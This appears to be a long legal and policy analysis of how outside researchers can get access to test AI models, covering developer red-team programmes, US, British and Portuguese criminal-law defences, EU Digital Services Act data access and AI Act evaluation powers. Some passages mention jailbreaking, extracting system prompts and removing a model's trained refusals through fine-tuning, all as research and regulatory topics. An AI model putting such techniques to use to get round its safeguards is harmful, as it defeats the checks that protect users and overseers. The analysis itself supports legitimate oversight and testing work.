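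Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data to detect misuse, and staff may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for refusing an organisation, including doubts about its identity, a government that might compel it to share its access, and military or intelligence customers. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

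These programmes do little for most people who study AI itself, because they let security professionals use the model to test other things, such as an employer's website. A university can apply, but looser filters on attack code don't help a researcher find out whether Claude gives worse medical advice to women. They are more useful to someone measuring how much the model could help a hacker, but she would still have to fit her project into a programme meant for protecting computer systems, and her results would describe the version that verified users get, not the public one.

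### The developers' case

Developers' strongest reason for keeping control is to prevent misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to fix flaws before attackers obtained similar models. Such a head start requires someone to choose who gets access. OpenAI likewise wants to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and it gave US and British government evaluators access to an earlier cyber model.

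This justifies careful selection for hacking and biology, but it has much less force for bias, where a successful test produces offensive text. It is also a weak objection to a legal safe harbour, which gives nobody a new ability. Longpre and colleagues argue that bans on research mostly discourage well-meaning people, while attackers keep exploiting the same flaws. The misuse argument is stronger against a technical safe harbour. If a company keeps an account open while its holder extracts instructions for a weapon, the company takes a real risk that she is lying about her research, and advance registration only reduces that risk.

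Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks. A US copyright exemption takes more than a year to obtain, and the British complaints procedure has no deadline. However, Anthropic acknowledges that high demand has delayed its Red Team reviews, and nobody can hold it to its targets. A fast first decision would leave time for a slower appeal to someone else.

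Another advantage is that a developer can see which of its safeguards stopped a request and loosen only that one, for a single customer. It also knows what its own staff have already tested. OpenAI makes the related point in its bounty rules that jailbreaks are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix one by one, and often need substantial research to address.

But the developer's knowledge has not made outside testing redundant. Longpre and colleagues cite outsiders who found that safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and others who used the company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals without being detected. A developer may be the best source of technical evidence about a request for access but still be a poor judge of the request, because the research could embarrass the company. An independent reviewer could ask the developer for that evidence.

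### The critics' case

Critics worry that companies will choose friendly testers. In 2024, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help with its access programmes, and that applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, though the study did not measure acceptance rates. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI also commissions work as it sees fit from its own network of outside red-teamers, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. The same worry applies to auditors a developer hires.

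Anthropic's detailed criteria answer part of this objection, because an applicant can see which certificate or registry entry she needs and doesn't have to know an employee. The criteria instead favour large, established organisations, a bias that is perhaps more defensible for dangerous work, but they still leave out a lone researcher who wants to test offensive uses. OpenAI's question about an applicant's contribution to the wider "ecosystem" leaves more room for favouritism, because two reviewers could easily answer it differently.

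Another objection is that the company can take the access away. A doctoral student might spend a year on a study and lose her account before the last experiment. Developers need some power to do this, because a thief could steal a verified user's password and a company that had to wait for a hearing could not stop him. That justifies an immediate suspension but not necessarily a permanent one. Anthropic's rule that reported flaws stay under the policy in force at the time is a sensible limit, though it protects the student only from a lawsuit.

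The lack of an independent appeal is harder to defend. The 2024 study found no appeals process at Anthropic. Anthropic says banned users can now ask its Safeguards team to review their bans. But that team also designs the detection systems and enforces the policy.

Anthropic's *Platform Security* reports 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for the second half of 2024, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. Most of the banned users were probably not researchers, and many may have deserved the ban, so the low rate doesn't prove that the reviews are unfair. The rate also doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans researchers by mistake, because the company doesn't count them separately. An outside reviewer of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed would need to see only the few appeals from people who had registered their research in advance. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic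 offers an outside reviewer in its published programme rules.

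## Criminal-law defences for people who test computer systems and AI models

A developer's promise not to sue a tester does not protect her from prosecution. The crimes that matter most to people who test AI are hacking and making or possessing illegal content. Hacking offences depend on permission, so a tester who has the system owner's consent usually commits none. Content offences can apply even when the owner consents. In Britain, a tester who gets an image generator to produce a picture of child sexual abuse has made an illegal image, even if the developer asked her to check its filter. The same is true of a developer that runs the test on its own model.

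### American hacking law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. For years, courts disagreed about whether people with a valid login exceeded their authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose. If they did, then arguably so did anyone who tested a chatbot in breach of its terms of service.

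The Supreme Court settled that point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act. In its view, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are closed to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his reason for looking did not matter.

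A researcher with an open account who asks a chatbot for a racist answer is in much the same position. The developer has allowed her to send prompts and read replies, and objects only to how she uses that access. An answer that the model has not yet written is also hard to describe as a closed file. She is at greater legal risk if she tries to extract the system prompt, which is already stored on the developer's computers. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can close part of a computer or whether contracts and company policies can too. A developer could therefore argue that its terms put the system prompt off limits.

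*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., concerned research much like bias testing of AI. Academics wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated against some applicants. They planned to create fictitious profiles and job adverts, which the sites' terms forbade, and they sued the government because they feared prosecution. Judge John Bates held that breaching a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that website owners could otherwise define crimes through their own terms. Since the planned research was lawful on this reading, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

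The district judge read the statute in the academics' favour but gave them no protection of their own, a result similar to the one supporters of the AI copyright exemption got in 2024. His reading does not bind other courts, although *Van Buren* has since strengthened it.

The law is much less favourable to testers once a developer has closed their account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and had tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit held that breaching the terms of service is not enough for liability, but that anyone who continues after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission acts without authorisation. A suspended researcher who opens a second account might therefore be committing a crime, even though the Copyright Office thought that opening one was probably not circumvention.

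### The Justice Department's promise not to charge

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research. Its policy defines that research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such devices or services safer. The definition comes largely from the copyright exemption for security research. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

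This definition fits a researcher who finds that a chatbot leaks other customers' conversations, but it fits a study of racial bias badly, a doubt that HackerOne's chief legal officer raised when her company published its AI safe harbour. Another part of the policy probably helps the bias researcher more, because it bars prosecutors from charging someone merely for breaking the terms of a service open to the general public. The department gave fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example of conduct that does not warrant charges by itself. This protection applies whether or not the research concerns security, but it ends when the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a letter that the user has received and understood.

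The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no rights enforceable in court, and the department can change it without Congress's approval. State prosecutors can still use their own hacking laws. A company can also sue under the federal Act if it shows a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year. That loss might include the cost of investigating what the tester did, though the Court in *Van Buren* linked "loss" to technological harm, which should help a tester who damaged nothing.

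### Security research in Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general defence for good-faith research. A person commits an offence by accessing a program or data knowing that she lacks authority, which depends on whether someone entitled to control the system consented to access "of the kind in question". Those words may give British prosecutors more room than *Van Buren* leaves American ones, because a developer could claim that it had consented to ordinary conversations but not to tests. Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, says in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* that police came to his door over research wrongly linked to the 2017 WannaCry attack.

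On 3 December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis promised a legal defence for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, provided they met "certain safeguards", according to CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, placed the reform in a National Security Bill. In July, the campaign's web page *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described that bill as forthcoming. The bill's progress since then is unconfirmed.

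The safeguards turned out to be strict. In May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described them, based on accounts from people the government had briefed. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4% of the country's security workforce. They would have to do the work themselves rather than direct others, and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real, although system owners routinely ask for proof before they act.

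Almost none of this proposal fits a test of a chatbot. Sending prompts is not scanning, and someone who measures how often a safeguard fails cannot stop at the first failure. It is also unclear whether a researcher who uses an AI agent to run her tests would be conducting them in person. The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That concern is reasonable, but a nationality rule does little to address it, since a French academic who reports a flaw is no more dangerous than a British one. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

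Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect in April 2026, changed the country's cybercrime law so that courts do not punish good-faith security research that meets certain conditions, even if the researcher had no explicit permission. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists several of these conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must not install malware or flood a system with traffic, and they have 10 days after the problem is solved to delete any data they obtained.

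An independent researcher could meet those terms. They would cover someone who discovers that a company's AI agent will disclose private files, but they would not clearly cover someone who studies biased answers.

### Britain's power to authorise tests for child abuse imagery

For illegal images, the British government chose to authorise particular testers, and announced the plan on 12 November 2025. The same day, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, published figures showing 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of the year, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were legally unable to test whether a model could produce such material, or took a significant legal risk if they did. As a result, most companies have relied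 on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they investigate whether a technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary model can create it. Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply, which cover child abuse images, extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and manuals on abusing children. The government's earlier version covered only tools for generating child abuse images.

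Parliament left the choice of testers to the minister. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF. AISI expects a "small number of organisations", and the Home Office noted that the minister could also authorise government staff. Section 111 neither excludes universities nor entitles them to an authorisation.

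The conditions for authorisation have also not been set yet. The regulations may let the minister attach conditions to an authorisation, vary or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs. They may also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. The Home Office justified the power to create this offence by citing the sensitivity of the material and the risk that an authorised tester might seriously breach safety rules. AISI is helping to design rules to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect testers' wellbeing.

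Parliament must approve the regulations but not the individual authorisations, which the Home Office described as an essentially contractual or regulatory matter. This lets the minister add a tester quickly when a new risk appears. It also means an organisation the minister turns down cannot appeal under section 111 and might have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers only whether the decision was lawful.

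The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June. These sections give the minister the power to create the defence but do not create it themselves. It is unconfirmed whether the minister has made any regulations or authorised anyone. Until the minister has done both, a tester who generates an illegal image to check a filter gets no protection from these sections.

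The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still marks this offence as not in force. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material* (2026), assures AI developers that the offence will not criminalise them, because it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose. People who act to prevent or investigate crime will have a defence, as will the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. A charity that examined such a model might qualify, but it would have to prove its purpose after being charged, whereas it could rely on an authorisation before it started.

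### No comparable defence in US federal law

US federal law bans producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A separate statute covers obscene drawings and other depictions of child abuse. Neither law has an exception for safety testing.

A narrow defence to a possession charge covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it is little use to a tester who sets out to measure how often a filter fails and who could also be charged with producing the images. The Justice Department's 2022 policy does not help the tester either, because it concerns only hacking charges.

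A related bill in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, introduced by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim in 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images. They would still be unable to check safely what a finished model can produce. It is unconfirmed whether Congress or any state has adopted a defence for such tests. If the British minister has not yet made regulations, British and American testers are for now in much the same position, although Britain has decided how it will let some of them work.

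### Permission to test without access to the model

Sections 111 and 112 do not oblige any developer to cooperate. A developer may apply to test its own model, let an authorised charity test it, or do neither. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, argued that such testing must be compulsory (*Law change set to allow AI testing to prevent creation of child sex abuse images*, The Independent, 2025), but Parliament passed the sections without requiring it. The safety protocol that AISI published with the child safety organisation Thorn is also voluntary.

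An authorised charity can test a downloadable model without the developer's help, but it still needs the developer's consent to test a model on a hosted service. Being able to test downloadable models is useful because AISI is particularly worried about offenders who run them on their own machines.

Section 112 does not list offences under the Computer Misuse Act, so an authorisation could excuse the charity for the image but not for unauthorised access to the developer's computers. The minister can add offences to the list, but adding unauthorised access would be very different from what Parliament debated, because it would affect the system's owner as well as the tester.

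Because a developer already has access to its own model, criminal law may have been the main obstacle to in-house testing, and the British scheme could make a large difference there. It offers much less to an outsider who wants to check an unwilling developer.

The defence could still help an outside tester a little by removing one legitimate reason to refuse her access. At present, a developer that switches off a filter for a charity might be helping it to commit a crime, and the developer's own servers would create any illegal image. If the regulations protect both the charity and the developer, a developer that still refuses will need another reason, such as cost or commercial secrecy. To make testing compulsory, Parliament would have to decide which developers must open their models, since many models cannot produce images, as well as who should get access and which safeguards should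 be removed.

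## Researchers' data access under the EU Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law, a public authority can order a company that runs one of the largest online services to give internal data to a named researcher, even one the company would never have chosen. This is probably the most developed existing way to make an unwilling company give a researcher access. But it covers only data, and people who test AI usually want to do something to the model itself.

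### Who must open up, and who may ask

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026). Most are social networks, online shops, porn sites and search engines. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

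Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that enforces the Act. The Coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base decides which researchers get the company's data. For most of the big platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply directly to the deciding Coordinator or go through the one in their own organisation's country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application.

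Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for becoming a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary for their project and proportionate to it. The project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what companies do about them, and applicants must publish the results free of charge.

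Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and minors, so a study of racial bias could well qualify. The definition of a research organisation, which comes from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, excludes freelance red-teamers and probably most commercial auditors. Approval covers one project, and a researcher who wants to compare two platforms has to apply twice.

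### From application to access

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and has been in force since 29 October 2025. The Coordinator has 80 working days, or longer if it explains the delay, to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the researcher why it will not. The request states what data the company must provide, how, and between which dates. It is binding, and under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a company "shall provide access" once the regulator has issued one.

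The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The Coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces these rules from the Act.

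When a company objects on security grounds, the Coordinator considers whether the company has substantiated the weakness it claims, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned access conditions already reduce the risk. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions.

One such condition is a secure processing environment, where the researcher can analyse the data without taking a copy. Its operator must log what she does, let her access only the data in the request and give her enough computing power. The company may not stop her using standard analytical tools unless the request itself restricts them. Casper et al. and Charnock et al. propose a similar arrangement for model weights.

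A company that disputes the Coordinator's decision has five working days to request mediation, at its own expense. The Coordinator may decline. If it accepts, the two sides have 20 working days from the company's request to start mediation and another 40 to finish. If they fail to agree, the Coordinator's decision stands. The Coordinator may invite the researcher to take part. The regulation does not offer mediation to a researcher whose application the Coordinator has rejected.

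If everyone uses all the time allowed, the procedure takes almost eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. That may be tolerable for a study of how a social network recommended posts last year, but an AI developer could easily have replaced the model that researchers wanted to study by then.

### Few applications and no known approvals

The Coordinators have decided very little so far. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's Coordinator, told its advisory board on 27 January that it had received nine applications. An article on Mondaq described the procedure as at a very early stage and predicted that the Irish regulator would soon issue a reasoned request. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September that no Coordinator had approved an application for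 internal data. It is unconfirmed whether any Coordinator has approved one since. The EU-wide number of applications and the average time taken are also unconfirmed.

In the week the procedure opened, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch applied for data about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. The 80 working days would have ended around the end of February 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes AlgorithmWatch as already using its access, but AlgorithmWatch mentions only a request in its own account, and Weller's report makes an approval unlikely.

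Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure. According to Weller, Coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. Researchers also have to guess what to ask for, because the catalogues of internal data that companies must publish are still superficial. Until Coordinators start issuing requests, nobody can tell how they will treat a company that objects that the data contains trade secrets.

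### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) gives researchers a right, under lighter conditions, to data that is already publicly accessible on a service, such as public posts. They apply to the company rather than to a regulator and do not need to belong to a research organisation, but they must still study systemic risks, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The right matters because researchers cannot practically study millions of posts by reading them one at a time, and platforms often block automated collection.

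Researchers' right to access public data has been in effect since 2023, and nearly all the enforcement has concerned it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Act. One of its three findings was that X had made access to public data too difficult for researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, stress that the fine did not concern internal data. X offered researchers the equivalent of a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

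X had approved only 4.7% of the requests it received. It had rejected researchers who could not prove they would use the data only to study systemic risks, a requirement the Commission considered too strict. According to the article *Digital Services Act* from the German outlet Netzpolitik, the Commission also said that taking more than two months over an application is an undue delay, and that a platform may not use its terms of service to ban all scraping.

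On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X must state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data, vet researchers faster, and give them free and generous access through its API (the interface programs use to fetch data). Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the change will last, because X is still challenging the decision in court. He also cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had given no applicant direct access.

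Researchers have sued for access themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, sued X in Germany in 2024 over data for a study of German elections. The court accepted that it had jurisdiction, but the group lost because it had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. The group sued again over the Hungarian elections and won. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it API access without a quota until 30 June, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*.

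In that case, a Berlin court ordered X to lift a rate limit for one research group. A similar order may not be available to an AI tester who needs to send 100,000 prompts, because X's quota only controlled how quickly the group could collect public posts, and lifting it did not change what the service produced. Other courts might also disagree with the Berlin court. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act.

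### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Act has no category for AI services, so the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classed it as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function alone. The company has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, including the one on researchers' access to data.

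It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations never involve a web search, and those are the ones most testers study. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. If it does not count, a study of how ChatGPT selects news sources would qualify for data access more easily than one of how it responds to a suicidal teenager. The Commission might clarify this when it evaluates the Act. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), it opened the evaluation, which includes the range of services covered, on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027.

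The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request. They include what individual users saw, the results of tests on new features, and records of how a company moderates content, with logs of changes to its systems. From OpenAI, a vetted researcher might therefore request:

- how often ChatGPT's filters blocked questions about an election, and when OpenAI changed them
- the results of trials that compared two versions of a feature
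- data on how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources
- samples of real conversations, under strict privacy conditions

Some of this data would be more useful than anything a researcher could learn by prompting the chatbot. For example, only OpenAI knows how often its users' prompts get past a filter, because a red-teamer can measure this only for her own prompts.

The researcher has a better chance of getting the system prompt under Article 40 than under European copyright law, because Article 40 does not require her to have lawful access to it already. She could argue that the prompt is part of how OpenAI moderates content. The weights would be much harder to get, because OpenAI would surely object on grounds of security and trade secrets, and few researchers studying systemic risk could show that they need them.

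OpenAI could also dispute that a prompt or a set of weights is "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) notes that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines the word, and that platforms prefer to read it as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. That reading is probably too narrow, because the examples in the delegated regulation go well beyond such datasets, but they do not include model weights.

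The right to public data may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are publicly accessible, since anyone can type a question and get an answer. If she were right, OpenAI might have to let her collect ordinary answers automatically and in bulk. OpenAI would reply that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it. It is unconfirmed whether any court or regulator has considered the point.

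### Why a right to data is not a right to test

Suppose a vetted researcher wants to know what ChatGPT would write about election fraud if OpenAI switched off its filters. OpenAI has no record of those answers, because the model has not generated them. A company may object that it does not have the requested data, and the regulation gives as an example of a good reason that the data do not exist. A claim under European copyright law fails for much the same reason.

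The Coordinator can set conditions on access, such as a data room, a secure connection or a confidentiality agreement, but these concern how the company hands over data it already holds. Nothing in Article 40 or the delegated regulation lets a Coordinator tell the company how its service should behave for a particular user. A Coordinator therefore could not order OpenAI to turn off a filter for a researcher or supply a model without trained refusals.

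Vetted status does not protect her account either. If she tries to jailbreak ChatGPT to check what she found in the data, OpenAI can suspend her for breaching its terms. She would keep access to the data in the reasoned request, because only the Coordinator can end that access early.

She could instead ask for the results of OpenAI's own red-teaming. These might show which attacks worked and how long OpenAI took to respond, and she would not have to send any forbidden prompts. But OpenAI would have chosen what to test and record. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, said at a Paris event in November 2026 that researchers need to check what platforms supply against other sources. The natural way to check a filter is to attack it from outside, which the Act does not oblige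 OpenAI to allow.

Regulators can demand more than researchers can. A designated company must explain to its Coordinator or the Commission how its algorithms work and how it tests them, and the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT. A separate EU law, the AI Act, gives the Commission the power to evaluate an AI model directly.

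## The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models

The AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest legal duty on a developer to open its model to inspection. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can then test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's records. But only the Commission holds this power, and its only known requests so far have been for information.

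### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

The AI Office normally starts by requesting information from developers. *Article 91*, as published online by the European Commission, allows it to request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

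*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The AI Office may check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information it received is not enough to show this. It may also investigate "systemic risks", which in the Act means large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second ground covers fewer models, but the AI Office does not have to request documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

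Under the Act, many investigations of systemic risk are expected to begin with a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert. The AI Office can act without an alert and is not required to act when it receives one.

### Which safeguards have to yield

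Article 92 mentions access through APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

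Those rules cover nearly every safeguard that obstructs an outside tester. The Commission can specify a minimum throughput, which deals with rate limits. If the evaluation concerns what the model could do, a filter that hides what it would otherwise write is presumably a constraint. The regulation does not mention helpful-only models, but if the developer's staff use one, the Commission can ask for it. If none exists, the Commission could ask for the weights and have an expert remove the trained refusals. It is less clear whether the Commission could make the developer train a new version.

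The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Ordinary testers have no such protection, and a developer that can read their prompts could fix the particular failures they are measuring and leave similar ones unfixed.

The main limit is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights if it wanted to know how often a chatbot refuses questions about explosives. A developer might also argue that the regulation goes further than Article 92, which names source code but not weights. That argument looks weak because Article 92 also refers broadly to other "technical means and tools", but no court is known to have ruled on it.

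### Who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, who may come from the scientific panel. It can choose panel members directly, but it finds other experts through an open call, a standing list or ordinary public procurement.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert for having such a contract. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know the work best, because organisations such as Apollo Research gained experience by testing models at the developers' invitation.

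A developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also end it if serious doubts later arise about the expert's independence or if the expert fails to keep information secure.

### Measures, fines and appeals

If the Commission has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk after an evaluation, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. According to the Commission's online text of *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

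These requests are effectively compulsory. The European Commission's online text of *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine developers that intentionally or negligently ignore them, break the Act's other rules on these models, or fail to give access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

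A developer has few formal chances to object before it gives access. The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

The developer has more rights once the Commission proposes a fine. The Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend.

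The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The case would start in the General Court, the lower of its two courts. The developer could probably use the same court to challenge a Commission decision demanding access, but the decision would normally remain in force during the case. Meanwhile, the developer would have to comply, persuade a judge to suspend the decision, or refuse and risk a fine.

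The Commission can act before any of this if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

### Trade secrets and security

When Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (March 2026) noted a different problem, contrasting the draft rules' broad access powers with the tightly structured rights of defence.

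Developers have some reason to worry about their secrets, because nothing in Article 92 lets them refuse access on the ground that a model contains trade secrets. A platform that receives a data request under the Digital Services Act can ask the regulator to amend it for that reason. The AI Act instead protects secrets after the Commission has obtained them. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep source code and trade secrets confidential, to ask only for data they strictly need and to protect that data against intrusion. Outside experts have the same duties, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

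Confidentiality duties do not prevent theft, however, and a copy of the weights on a second set of computers gives attackers a second target. The Commission can avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own infrastructure, which the implementing regulation allows but does not require. Switching off logs is also risky because developers use them to detect intruders. If someone stole an expert's password during an evaluation, the developer might not find out. The regulation lets the Commission have logs switched off only as far as necessary, so a developer should be able to keep recording who connects without recording what they ask.

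The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed the draft rules in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, saying they provided "much-needed legal certainty". This fairly answers part of the industry's complaint, because the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in advance. A developer therefore at least knows what it has to supply and can challenge specific terms.

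### The first four months of enforcement

Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Full enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

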